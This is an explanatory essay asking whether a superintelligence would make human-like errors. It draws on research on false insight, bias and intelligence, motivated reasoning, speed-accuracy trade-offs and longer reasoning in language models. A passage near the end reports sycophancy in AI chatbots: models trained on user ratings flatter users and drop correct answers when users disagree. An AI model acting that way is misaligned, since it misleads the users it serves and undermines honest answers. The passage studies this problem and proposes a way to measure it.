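The same group tested the idea on broader claims in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*. According to The Psychologist, participants read 15 statements on topics such as free will, and half of them had to unscramble the last word. Again, an irrelevant aha moment could make a claim seem truer. The paper suggests the QAnon conspiracy theory as a possible real-life example, because its followers received vague clues and found the patterns for themselves.

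A machine might have no such feeling, but any mind that has more ideas than it can check needs a quick signal of which ones are worth checking, and it could misread that signal in the same way.

### False memories and apophenia

Many people who study the words "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream" later remember confidently that "sleep" was on the list. The psychologists Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna explain this by distinguishing memory for exact words from memory for gist, or general meaning. Someone who grasps that the list is about sleep remembers its gist strongly, and the word "sleep" fits that gist.

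Experiments have confirmed their theory's odd prediction that this kind of false memory can increase from childhood to adulthood. Young children are worse at connecting words by meaning, so they falsely remember "sleep" less often. Adults also remember more of the words that were on the list. The ability that improves with age therefore produces more true memories and more false ones, as we would expect if insight and false inference come from the same process.

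This doesn't mean that adults have worse memories than children, who are more prone to other errors, such as accepting an interviewer's false suggestion. Grimmer and colleagues found that people who had more false insights on the traps also made more gist errors, wrongly recalling those answers as words from the list. But the correlation was only 0.18, so either one accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other.

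In 1958 the German psychiatrist Klaus Conrad coined the word "apophenia" for seeing meaningful connections among unrelated things, which he had noticed in the early stages of schizophrenia. Healthy people have a milder form, as when a gambler sees a pattern in the spins of a roulette wheel. If insight and false patterns come from the same process, people prone to apophenia might also be better at finding real patterns.

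*Schizotypy and Performance on an Insight Problem-Solving Task* slightly supports this. In an online study, 121 people worked on number problems that had a hidden rule. Those with more persecutory ideas, such as the belief that others are plotting against them, were more likely to discover the rule. Each extra point on the scale for these ideas was associated with about 5% higher odds of discovering it. However, the study was exploratory and looked at five groups of traits, so there was about an 8% chance of finding at least one link this strong by luck alone.

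Other evidence suggests that false beliefs come less from having strange ideas than from failing to reject them. *Are Psychotic Experiences Related to Poorer Reflective Reasoning?* reports that people with more psychotic-like experiences were more likely to find impressive-sounding but empty sentences profound. They did not have smaller vocabularies or do worse with numbers. The paper concludes that these people reflect less on their ideas but that their basic reasoning ability is intact. The finding is a correlation, so it can't establish cause.

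### How bold ideas change the share that are true

Suppose that a fraction p of the ideas that occur to a mind are true. It accepts true ideas at a rate h and false ones at a rate f. Then

share of accepted ideas that are true = ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

Bayes's rule applies here too, with ideas in place of sonar echoes. If a mind accepts 90% of true ideas and 10% of false ones (h = 0.9 and f = 0.1), and half of the ideas it considers are true, then 90% of the ideas it accepts will be true.

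Suppose the same mind becomes bolder, and only one in a hundred of its new ideas is true. Its judgement is as good as before, so out of 1,000 ideas it accepts 9 of the 10 true ones and 99 of the 990 false ones. Only 9 of its 108 new beliefs, or about 8%, are true.

| Share of ideas that are true (p) | Share of accepted ideas that are true, if f = 0.1 | Value of f needed to keep that share at 90% |
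|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.011 |
| 1% | 8% | 0.001 |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.0001 |

When true ideas are rare, f has to fall about as fast as p does to keep the share of false beliefs from rising. If a mind's ideas become ten times less likely to be true, it must become about ten times better at rejecting false ones.

It could try to do this by raising its standards. Suppose that true ideas seem more convincing than false ones on average, but that the two overlap, like two bell curves of the same width. If the mind in the example demands enough conviction to bring f down to 0.001, h falls to about 0.3. With p at 1%, about 75% of the ideas it accepts would then be true, up from 8%, but it would reject about 70% of the true ideas. To lower f that far and still accept 90% of true ideas, it has to get better at telling true ideas from false ones.

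The formula doesn't determine how large p would be for a superintelligence. Grimmer and colleagues interpret their results using the "Eureka heuristic", a theory that an aha picks out ideas that fit what a person already knows. On this theory, the reliability of insights depends on the knowledge behind them. A mind that knew far more astronomy than Kepler might never have considered the solids, so a larger share of its distant associations could be true. But if it used this advantage to consider even more distant ones, p would fall again.

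### Having an idea and accepting it

Kepler once worked out an orbit for Mars that disagreed with the astronomer Tycho Brahe's observations by up to 8 minutes of arc, about a quarter of the moon's width. He trusted the observations, so he rejected the orbit. He lost some time on it, but he would have formed a false belief only if he had accepted it.

The argument from insight is strongest as a claim about which ideas come to mind, rather than which ones are believed. The experiments with anagrams and word lists give fairly good reason to think that the same associations lead to both right and wrong answers, so a mind that makes more associations will probably think of more falsehoods. These become false beliefs only if the mind goes on to accept them. *Tulving's (1989) Doctrine of Concordance Revisited* similarly describes the aha in the Eureka heuristic as an alert, and the decision about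 what to do with it as a separate step.

Some of the mistakes in these experiments would have been easy to catch. GARDENER has two Rs, but the letters of ENDANGER include only one. Anyone who counted the Rs would have rejected the answer, however sudden and satisfying it was.

It is harder to check an idea when no answer key exists. In *The Aha! Glow*, McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to solve 30 three-word puzzles and to think of creative uses for a brick, a tin can and a cardboard box. On the puzzles, the strength of an insight was a good guide to whether the answer was right, with an average correlation of 0.59. For the creative uses, the correlation between the strength of the insight and independent judges' ratings was only 0.16. People's own ratings rose much more steeply with the strength of the insight than the judges' ratings did, so people most overrated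 the ideas that felt most like insights.

McGuinness and colleagues also reanalysed the diaries of 53 professional writers and 45 physicists, who had recorded their most creative idea each day for two weeks. Six months later, the writers' average rating of their aha ideas had dropped from 5.07 to 4.59 out of 7, while the physicists' had risen from 3.98 to 4.45. The researchers suggest that the difference arose because physicists tend to work on problems with one checkable answer. But the two groups differ in many other ways, and a higher rating does not show that an idea is true.

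The same study comes closest to testing whether more insightful people make more mistakes. People who had more creative ideas about bricks and boxes also felt stronger insights on the word puzzles, with a correlation of 0.27. They were neither significantly more accurate nor less accurate on those puzzles. More creative people seem to have felt more conviction without making more errors, at least on puzzles where a wrong answer is easy to spot.

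A person can check in a couple of seconds whether "apple" combines with "crab", "pine" and "sauce". Checking an idea can also take much longer. Kepler's model of the solar system, built on the five regular solids, allowed exactly six planets, and nobody discovered a seventh until 1781.

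## Whether more intelligent people hold fewer false beliefs

The chemist Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes and later spent years claiming that large doses of vitamin C could help treat cancer. Trials at the Mayo Clinic found no benefit. Plenty of less brilliant people believed the claim too, so this one story can't show that intelligence gives no protection against false beliefs, though people tell stories like it to make that point.

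When psychologists test people's intelligence and count their mistakes, they find that more intelligent people are right more often on most tasks, but several well-known biases affect them about as much as they affect anyone else. Psychologists have also argued for more than a decade about whether intelligent people are especially bad at judging evidence against their own political side.

### Accuracy in general

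The cognitive reflection test measures whether people check the first answer that comes to mind. In a typical question, people are told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and they have to work out the price of the ball. The right answer is 5 cents. Many people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

*Does it make sense to talk about “rational people”?* reports the psychologist Keith Stanovich's results from a 15-question test of common biases. People got 6.88 questions right on average, or 46%. Their scores correlated 0.41 with IQ and 0.49 with the cognitive reflection test. If both IQ and bias scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.41 means that when you pick two people at random, the one with the higher IQ will do better on the bias test about 63% of the time.

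Other kinds of error show a similar pattern. People who witness an event and later hear a false account of it sometimes remember the false details as real. *Do cognitive abilities reduce eyewitness susceptibility to the misinformation effect?* reviews a study of 436 people in which those with higher non-verbal intelligence made this mistake less often (a correlation of -0.29). The correlation with verbal intelligence was weaker (-0.13).

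*Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, a meta-analysis of 30 studies, examined choices between gambles. Earlier studies had conflicting results on whether people with lower cognitive ability avoid risks or seek them, apparently because these people make more random errors. Suppose a test has ten choices, and a sensible person would take the safe option in eight of them. Someone who chose at random would take the risky option about five times, and so would seem to seek risk. If a sensible person would take the risky option in eight of them, the same random chooser would seem to avoid risk.

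Forecasting resembles a superintelligence's work more closely, since nobody has the answers in advance. The psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues studied 743 people who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 world events over two years. People with higher cognitive ability were more accurate, as were people who knew more about politics, thought more open-mindedly, or revised their forecasts more often. People who do well on reasoning tests also tend to believe less in the paranormal and in conspiracy theories, though the link is weak.

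Burgoyne (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, notes that tests of rationality and intelligence correlate positively, and questions whether they measure different things. Dolan (2025), in *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots*, describes research that goes further, suggesting that making illogical choices might simply be another measure of lower intelligence. Stanovich disagrees, and some results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the two are the same.

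### Biases that intelligence hardly reduces

*On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reported seven studies in which many biases had no correlation with cognitive ability. One was the framing effect, in which people like an operation better when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die. Another was the conjunction effect, in which people think a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller.

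In later work, summarised in the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, Stanovich's group found that "myside bias", the habit of judging evidence from one's own point of view, was virtually independent of intelligence among university students. In one set of tests, students showed this bias on 15 policy questions, and it was no smaller among the more able half on any of them. The students also neglected base rates more or less regardless of intelligence. A sonar operator would make this mistake by forgetting that only 2% of echoes come from mines.

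In some framing experiments, half the students read that 90% of patients survive, the other half read that 10% die, and psychologists compare the two groups. Nobody sees both versions, so even a clever student has no warning that the wording might be affecting her. The British Psychological Society article limits its claim about framing and base rates to experiments like this. *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases* cites a study that found the opposite for framing, where intelligence was the only significant predictor of who resisted it. A difference in design might explain the disagreement, because a student who sees both versions can notice that they mean the same thing.

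In a further experiment, Stanovich and West found biases that more able people do tend to avoid. One is probability matching. Suppose 70% of the cards in a deck are red, and you have to guess the colour of each card. Many people guess red about 70% of the time, so they are right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If they guessed red every time, they would be right 70% of the time. More able people were also less prone to belief bias, which means accepting a bad argument because its conclusion is true.

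These puzzles give a clever person something to work out, whereas a student who reads only one version of a medical statistic doesn't know there is anything to correct. Jackson, Kleitman and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive Abilities, Monitoring Confidence, and Control Thresholds Explain Individual Differences*, gave 250 people seven tasks of this sort. Reasoning ability helped, and so did being less sure of one's answers and requiring more certainty before settling on one.

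Some of the low correlations may come from poor measurement. *Overemphasized “g”* argues that anyone who claims that rationality differs from intelligence must first show that the tests of bias are reliable. Random error in either test makes two things look less related than they are:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

Suppose the true correlation between intelligence and some bias is 0.5. If the intelligence test has a reliability of 0.9 and a single question about the bias has a reliability of 0.2, researchers will observe a correlation of only about 0.21. A 15-question test averages out some of the random error, which may be one reason it gave the higher figure of 0.41. But random error can't explain the myside results, because it mostly cancels out when researchers compare the average bias of two large groups.

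Intelligent people may also be worse at seeing their own biases. Most people think they are less biased than others, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. In 2012 Richard West, Russell Meserve and Stanovich found that the blind spot was larger in people who scored higher on measures of cognitive sophistication, even though these people were generally no less biased on the study's problems.

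A New Yorker article then said that smart people are more susceptible to biases in general. *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the researchers had instead said that most biases are weaker in more able people or unrelated to ability, and that the blind spot is an exception.

### Reading evidence against one's own side

Imagine that researchers compare cities that banned people from carrying concealed handguns with cities that didn't.

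| | Crime increased | Crime decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

The cities with a ban did better. Crime fell in 75 of those 298 cities, or 25%, but in only 21 of the 128 cities without a ban, or 16%. Many people say the cities with a ban did worse because crime did not fall in 223 of them, compared with 107 of the others. They overlook that more cities had a ban to begin with.

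Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave problems like this to 1,111 American adults. Some saw the handgun table, and others saw the same numbers in a table about a skin cream. The researchers swapped the column headings for half of each group, so that the right answer about handguns sometimes fit liberals' views and sometimes conservatives'. Overall, 59% of participants answered incorrectly.

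People who were better with numbers did better on the skin cream question, and about 75% of the top tenth got it right. Only 57% of the top tenth got the handgun question right. In the researchers' statistical model, people who were good with numbers were 45 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it suited their politics than when it didn't. For people who were bad with numbers, the gap was 25 points. The 20-point difference between those gaps had a margin of error of 16 points.

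Kahan and colleagues explained this by incentives. Being wrong about gun control does a voter no harm, because one person's opinion won't change the law, but if she disagrees with all her friends, she may lose some of them. She therefore accepts a quick answer that suits her side and looks harder at the numbers only when it doesn't, so being good at arithmetic helps her only in the second case. The researchers added that few factual questions divide people like this. Americans don't have to choose a political side on whether antibiotics work, for example.

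If this were right, it would be the best human evidence that more intelligence can make some false beliefs worse, but other researchers have had trouble repeating it. Ballarini and Sloman, in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, found that people favoured their own side, but did not find that more numerate people did so more strongly. *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018) reprints Kahan's complaint to them that calling this a failed replication was misleading, because their sample differed from his in size and in its range of numeracy and ideology.

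Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) tried to answer that objection in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They recruited 2,355 people from a panel designed to represent the whole country, which one of the original researchers had agreed was representative enough. They used the original numbers but asked about five political topics. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the answer suited their side. More numerate people were also right more often, by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited them.

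On gun control, the original topic, the pattern was even reversed. People in the lower half for numeracy did 19 points better when the answer suited them, while people in the upper half did only 2 points better. That difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that numerate people are more biased.

A weaker version of the effect may still hold. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, tested 1,000 adults. They found the effect when they sorted people by their existing views on gun control, but not when they sorted them by political identity. Sorting people in two ways gave them two chances to find the effect by luck, and they had already analysed 429 of their cases when they registered their plan.

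*Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) objects on philosophical grounds to Kahan's explanation. It argues that even if the effect is real, the mechanism Kahan describes involves a motive to reason but no motivated reasoning. A person who works harder on a surprising table may still interpret it honestly. Her mistake is not checking the tables that don't surprise her. A machine with no political side could make the same mistake if it saved effort by checking only the results it didn't expect.

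Making the problem easier can remove much of the bias. *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) used a table about Muslim prayer rooms and support for extremism. Instructions on how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but adding the percentages to the table reduced it substantially. People seem to rely on their opinions when the calculation takes too much effort. A superintelligence would find this calculation very easy, so it wouldn't need to rely on its opinions here, but it might do so on problems that were hard even for it.

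### False news and the pandemic

For a 2019 paper, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 3,446 people to sort true headlines from false ones, and concluded that people who fall for false news are lazy rather than biased. Rand is also one of the three researchers who failed to replicate Kahan's result, so the two findings aren't entirely independent.

*Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) combined the raw data from 31 American experiments, in which 11,561 people made 256,337 judgements about headlines. People were right 68% of the time. The analysis measured people's ability to distinguish true and false headlines separately from their tendency to call headlines true. Someone who believes every headline, for example, has a strong tendency to call headlines true but no ability to tell them apart.

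People who did better on the cognitive reflection test were much better at telling true from false. The effect was 0.66, on a scale where the average person's ability was 1.19. Years of formal education made no clear difference. But people of both parties were more inclined to believe headlines that suited their party (an effect of 0.29), and this bias was stronger in more analytical people (by a further 0.16). *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* describes an earlier analysis that found no such difference, and Sultan and colleagues advise caution because the difference they found is small.

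More analytical people could therefore be slightly more partisan and still hold fewer false beliefs. *Emotional responses and engagement with misinformation in adolescents* summarizes studies in which more analytical people believed less false news, even when it agreed with their views. But the ability to tell true from false may matter less where opinion is very divided. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* cites research on COVID-19 vaccines in which people's leaning for or against vaccination predicted their belief in misinformation better than that ability did.

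Two studies of the pandemic seem to contradict each other. PsyPost's *Study finds coronavirus-related polarization is stronger among people higher in cognitive ability* describes a survey that followed 1,267 Americans from February to July 2020. Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about the virus if they scored higher on tests of numeracy and vocabulary. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, 1,114 people read tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns, and Democrats and Republicans did equally well whichever side the numbers supported.

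Both could be right. Intelligent people may read a table of data fairly, but they may also follow the news more closely and learn more about what their own side thinks. The opinions of intelligent people on opposing sides would then move apart because they started from different information.

### What carries over to machines

Evidence from humans suggests that intelligence generally reduces error, though modestly and unevenly. It helps most when people can tell that they have a problem to solve, and little when they have no sign that they might be wrong. The claim that intelligence makes political beliefs less accurate now looks doubtful.

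It would be rash to extrapolate this trend linearly to a superintelligence. On the 15-question test, each additional standard deviation of IQ (15 points) is associated with about 0.95 more right answers, so a perfect score would take an IQ of about 228. There is no reason to expect the trend to stay linear that far, and a machine that simply knew the list of biases might get full marks. The studies tested only humans, many of them university students, who cover a tiny part of the range of possible minds.

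A machine might also lack our reasons for fooling ourselves. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that self-deception evolved because people lie more convincingly when they believe the lie. Kahan's voter has a different reason, which is that she might otherwise lose her friends. Both reasons depend on living among other people, so a machine with nobody to deceive and no friends to lose would have neither.

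But training can give a machine other biases. Developers often train chatbots by having people rate their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. The resulting tendency to tell users what they want to hear is called sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering, and admitted relying too much on users' short-term reactions.

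In 2022 Ethan Perez and his colleagues found that larger language models were more likely than smaller ones to repeat a user's opinions back. In August 2025 Anthropic reported tests of several of its own and OpenAI's models. All of them showed some sycophancy except OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Claude Opus 4 was far more capable than any model Perez had tested and still showed some, so greater capability had not been enough to eliminate sycophancy.

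Kahan's method suggests a good way to measure sycophancy, which is to ask a model the same question twice and change only the opinion the user claims to hold. A more capable model could score higher on exams and still mislead more of the users who are wrong. As an invented example, suppose an older model answers 70% of questions correctly on its own but abandons 10% of those correct answers when a user disagrees. It will be right 63% of the time when the user is wrong. A newer model that answers 95% correctly on its own but abandons 40% of those answers will be right only 57% of the time.

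A model can give a sycophantic answer without holding a false belief. If it changes its answer to suit each user, it has no stable belief, though the user may come away with a false one. The problem is worse when the people who rate the answers are mistaken, because they will reward the model for agreeing with them and mark it down for being right. A more capable model will be better at working out what they believe.

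## The trade-off between speed and accuracy in a decision

A mind with none of these biases would still make mistakes if it had to act before it had enough evidence. Suppose a sonar operator is pinging an object on the seabed to find out whether it is a mine, while her ship sails towards it. With enough pings she will almost certainly get the right answer. If she decides after one ping, she will often be wrong, but if she waits for a hundred, the ship may already have hit a mine.

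Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, traces the first experiment on choices to 1911, when Henmon asked people which of two lines was longer and found that their accuracy varied with the time they took. Later researchers found the trade-off in monkeys, in bumblebees and in ants looking for a nest. *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* describes it as unavoidable for anyone who tries to answer quickly and accurately from uncertain information.

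Two minds can face the same trade-off between speed and accuracy and still have very different error rates. A superintelligence would face this trade-off too, but that alone doesn't show that it would make as many mistakes as we do.

### When to stop collecting evidence

During the Second World War, Turing and the statistician Abraham Wald separately worked out how to make decisions from evidence that arrives piece by piece. A factory can use Wald's version, the sequential probability ratio test, to decide when it has inspected enough items to reject a batch, and the same test works for sonar.

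Suppose half the objects in these waters are mines and the rest are rocks. A mine returns a hard echo two times in three, and a rock does so one time in three. By Bayes's rule, each hard echo doubles the odds that the object is a mine, and each soft echo halves them. The operator starts at even odds and decides in advance to stop when the odds reach 8 to 1 either way. Two hard echoes raise the odds to 4 to 1, a soft one lowers them to 2 to 1, and two more hard ones raise them to 8 to 1, so she calls the object a mine after five pings.

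Odds of 8 to 1 mean that she will be wrong one time in nine, or 11%, and she will need seven pings on average. If she instead sent exactly seven pings at every object and went with the majority, she would be wrong 17% of the time, and she would need 13 pings at every object to get below 11%. The sequential test does better because it stops early on the clear cases and saves the extra pings for the unclear ones. If she demands odds of 64 to 1, she will be wrong only 1.5% of the time, but she will need about 17 pings on average.

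In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other method with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. A superintelligence that heard only "hard" or "soft" after each ping could therefore do no better than a careful operator working through the method by hand. To beat her, it would have to get more information out of each ping or send pings faster.

### The drift-diffusion model

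If the pings come very fast and each one carries very little information, Wald's test turns into the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to describe quick choices between two options. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, set out its mathematics. Write x for the balance of evidence so far, with positive values favouring the right answer. It starts at zero and changes in each short interval dt by

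dx = A dt + c dW

A is the average rate at which evidence for the right answer builds up, and c dW is random noise of size c. The decider stops when x reaches a threshold, +z for the right answer or −z for the wrong one. Then

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2Az/c²))

mean decision time = (z/A) tanh(Az/c²)

The function tanh is close to 1 unless the threshold is low, so the time is roughly z/A, the distance to the threshold divided by the speed. With c = 1, the formulas give these values:

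| Rate of evidence (A) | Threshold (z) | Error rate | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11.9% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8% | 1.93 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.25% | 2.99 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.8% | 0.48 |

Someone with A = 1 can make fewer mistakes only by taking longer. Someone with A = 2 faces the same trade-off, but at z = 1 she is both faster and more accurate than the first person was at that threshold. If she took as long as the first person did at z = 2, she would hardly ever be wrong.

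The table also shows that each step up in z adds about one unit of time and divides the error rate by about seven. At that rate, someone with A = 1 would need only about nine times as long per decision to cut their error rate from 11.9% to one in a million.

The model assumes that the noise averages out over time, but in real decisions some errors persist. Some rocks are shaped like mines and return hard echoes every time. For these A is negative, so further pings only make the operator surer of the wrong answer. If A varies between objects along a bell curve, the error rate can't fall below the share of objects for which A is negative, however much time the operator takes. When the average A is 1, that share is about 6 in 10,000 if the standard deviation is 0.31, and 16% if it is 1.

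A decider can also be bad at adding up evidence. She might forget the early echoes, or she might let them affect how much weight she gives later ones. Bogacz and colleagues show that if she has to answer at a set time, either fault causes some errors, no matter how late that time is. With A = 1 and c = 1, her error rate levels off at 7.9% whether she forgets early evidence at a rate of 1 per unit of time or amplifies it at that rate. A more intelligent mind could avoid both faults, but the misleading rocks would fool it too unless it found a different kind of evidence, for example by sending a diver.

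### How people make the trade-off

Bogacz and colleagues had 20 adults watch dots moving on a screen and press a key to say whether most were going left or right. Each right answer earned one cent. In some blocks the next set of dots appeared half a second after each answer, while in others people had to wait longer, or wait an extra 1.5 seconds after a mistake.

The researchers fitted the model to a typical participant, whose threshold was 0.16 with the half-second wait and no penalty, and 0.26 with the penalty. In the model, including its variation in A and in the starting point, those thresholds give about 15% errors at half a second per choice and about 4% at 0.63 seconds. Taking about an eighth of a second longer per choice therefore removed roughly three-quarters of the mistakes.

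If people wanted only to earn as much as possible per minute, they should have treated a two-second wait after every answer the same as a half-second wait with a 1.5-second penalty for mistakes. This participant used a threshold of 0.22 in the first case and 0.26 in the second. With only one person, the difference could be chance, but the paper also cites other research in which people gave up some reward to be right more often. Bogacz, Hu and colleagues (2010) tested the question directly in *Do humans produce the speed-accuracy tradeoff that maximizes reward rate?* Heitz notes that not everyone in that study responded to changes in the wait, and that even the most sensitive people can need 20 trials to adjust.

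People can also learn to risk mistakes in order to answer quickly. In an experiment that Heitz describes, the psychologist Paul Fitts gave people one point for an answer that was fast and right. When people lost half a point for a slow right answer and only a tenth of a point for a fast wrong one, they answered quickly. When he swapped those two penalties, people were slower and more accurate.

The trade-off between speed and accuracy makes a single error rate hard to interpret. If a person gets 10% of answers wrong and a machine gets 5% wrong, the machine may be more able, or it may just be more cautious. Many experiments tell people to be as fast and as accurate as possible, and one psychologist joked that a computer would reject these instructions as insoluble.

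To separate ability from caution, researchers can test people at several deadlines. Heitz and Randall Engle showed people strings of letters such as HHSHH and asked for the middle letter, with deadlines from 200 to 700 milliseconds. They compared people with high and low working memory capacity, which tends to go with intelligence. Both groups did little better than guessing at the shortest deadlines and were about equally accurate at the longest, but the high-capacity group's accuracy rose faster in between. Testing only at the shortest or longest deadline would have shown almost no difference. On harder tasks, the slower group might not catch up however long the deadline.

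### When more thought is worth its cost

The same stopping problem arises when a mind already has all its evidence and is deciding how long to think about it. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, proposed that a rational person should count the cost of thinking itself. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the AI researchers Eric Horvitz, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this into a theory of how computers should spend their time, called rational metareasoning. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, gives the rule. Choose the computation for which

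(expected value of the best action after the computation) − (cost of the computation)

is greatest.

Suppose a mistake costs $100 and each unit of time costs $1. If someone with A = 1 raises her threshold from 1 to 2, she saves an average of $10.12 in mistakes per decision and spends an extra $1.17 on time. Going from 2 to 3 saves another $1.55 and costs $1.06. Going from 3 to 4 would save only 21 cents and cost $1.01, so she should stop at 3, where she will be wrong about once in 400 decisions.

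Suppose that a machine gets evidence at the same rate but its time costs one cent per unit. It should keep collecting evidence until it reaches a threshold of 5, where it will be wrong about once in 22,000 decisions. The machine is no smarter than she is, but its cheaper time removes about 98% of the mistakes that were worth tolerating at her cost. A rational mind should tolerate some errors, because removing the last few costs more than it saves, but how many depends heavily on what its time costs.

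Griffiths argues that many features of human thought come from three limits. People have less than a million hours of experience to learn from in a lifetime. Each person's computing power is limited to one brain of fixed size. People also can't copy what they know into someone else's head. He traces many human errors to the shortcuts people take because of these limits.

Machines can escape all three limits to some extent. The text used to train GPT-3 would take about 5,000 years to read aloud without stopping, and what one machine learns can be copied into another. More computing can also replace cleverness. The fastest human solvers of the Rubik's cube use methods that fit in a short booklet and take around 50 moves, while a computer with a very large table of stored answers never needs more than 20 moves.

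But Griffiths also describes machines that would face the same limits we do. A space probe far from Earth has little power, a slow radio link and decisions that can't wait, so it might have to think much as people do. A superintelligence in a data centre would be less constrained, but it would still have to divide its computing among its tasks. The language models of 2026 break hard problems into steps, as people do, which suggests that computing is scarce for them too. They may also have learned to do this from human writing.

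### Longer reasoning in language models

Since 2024, AI companies have trained language models to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Users can often choose how much effort such a model spends, which is rather like choosing z.

In September 2024 OpenAI reported that o1, its first model of this type, solved 74% of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics competition when it made one attempt at each. When it made 64 attempts and gave its most common answer, it solved 83%. If every attempt at every problem had an independent 74% chance of success, the most common answer would almost never have been wrong. Evidently most attempts failed on some problems, which were o1's equivalent of the rocks shaped like mines.

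Extra accuracy can be expensive for a given model. In December 2024 ARC Prize, an organisation that tests AI systems on visual puzzles, reported that a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on one set of puzzles and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing, which removed about half of its errors. A year later, ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% on the same type of puzzle for about $12 per puzzle, while o3's best result had cost an estimated $4,500 per puzzle. The newer model was cheaper and more accurate, like the decider in the table whose A was 2.

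More reasoning can also make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which models became less accurate the longer they reasoned. In one question, you have an apple and an orange, there is a 61% probability that they are of particular varieties, and you must work out how many fruits you have. The answer is two, but Anthropic's Claude models were more likely to be distracted by the irrelevant number when they reasoned for longer. OpenAI's models mostly ignored such distractions but tended to treat a question that resembled a famous puzzle as if it were that puzzle.

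In another task, models had to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. At first they relied mainly on hours of study, which was a sensible guess and the best predictor. With longer reasoning, they gave more weight to weaker predictors such as sleep and stress. Showing them some students with known grades largely fixed this. The researchers deliberately looked for tasks on which reasoning does harm, so we can't infer from their results how common such tasks are.

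Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More Always Help?*, studied more ordinary problems, including mathematics. When a model was about to finish, they made it continue by adding a word such as "Wait". Accuracy rose at first and then fell. They suggest that extra reasoning spreads the model's answers more widely, which at first makes the right answer more likely and later makes it less likely. Using the same amount of computing for several separate attempts and a vote was up to 20% more accurate than extending a single attempt. In 2026 some of the researchers who used the fruit question reported that models' mistakes also become less consistent as their reasoning gets longer.

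Good proved in 1967 that an ideal reasoner can't expect to decide worse by looking at free evidence first. The language models did decide worse after free reasoning, so they fall short of that ideal. Longer reasoning gave them no new facts about the fruit, but it did give them more opportunities to misuse the facts they had. A reasoner with this flaw may decide best by stopping well before time runs out, even if the extra time is free.

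A developer can find when a model should stop thinking by measuring its accuracy at several lengths of reasoning and choosing the most accurate length. A superintelligence could do the same for itself, but this works only on tasks with known answers. It would have to guess how long to think about a problem unlike any it had seen.

### Deadlines that shrink as machines improve

Could haste make a superintelligence wrong as often as we are? The drift-diffusion model gives a fairly exact answer. Suppose a decider wants as many right answers per second as possible, and a mistake costs her nothing except time. Write R for A²/c², which measures how fast useful evidence comes in, and D for the time that each decision uses up apart from the deciding itself, including any penalty for a mistake. The best threshold that Bogacz and colleagues derive then satisfies

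eᵘ + u = 1 + 2RD, where u = 2Az/c²

and the error rate is 1/(1 + eᵘ). So the best error rate depends only on R multiplied by D. The table compares a person with a machine that takes in evidence a hundred times as fast.

| Decider | R | D (seconds) | Best error rate | Mean decision time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 10 | 5.2% | 1.3 |
| Machine at the person's pace | 100 | 10 | 0.05% | 0.04 |
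| Machine at ten times the pace | 100 | 1 | 0.5% | 0.03 |
| Machine at a hundred times the pace | 100 | 0.1 | 5.2% | 0.01 |

At the person's pace, the machine makes about a hundredth as many mistakes. It gets the same share of its decisions wrong as she does only if it also has to decide a hundred times as fast, and it then makes about a hundred times as many mistakes per hour. With a fixed deadline T, the error rate depends on R multiplied by T, so the machine's error rate matches hers only if T shrinks in proportion as R grows. Harder problems could have a similar effect by lowering R.

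Many deadlines don't get shorter when the decision-maker gets faster. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, mentions that a missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, and about 5 minutes between Islamabad and Delhi. A person and a machine would have the same time to judge whether a warning is real, so the machine could use its greater speed to be right more often. Similarly, an airbag system has 15 to 30 milliseconds to decide whether to open the airbag, a limit set by the crash rather than the speed of the electronics. Sandberg notes that engineers could already meet that deadline in the early 1970s, and that they have since used faster electronics mostly to improve the decision.

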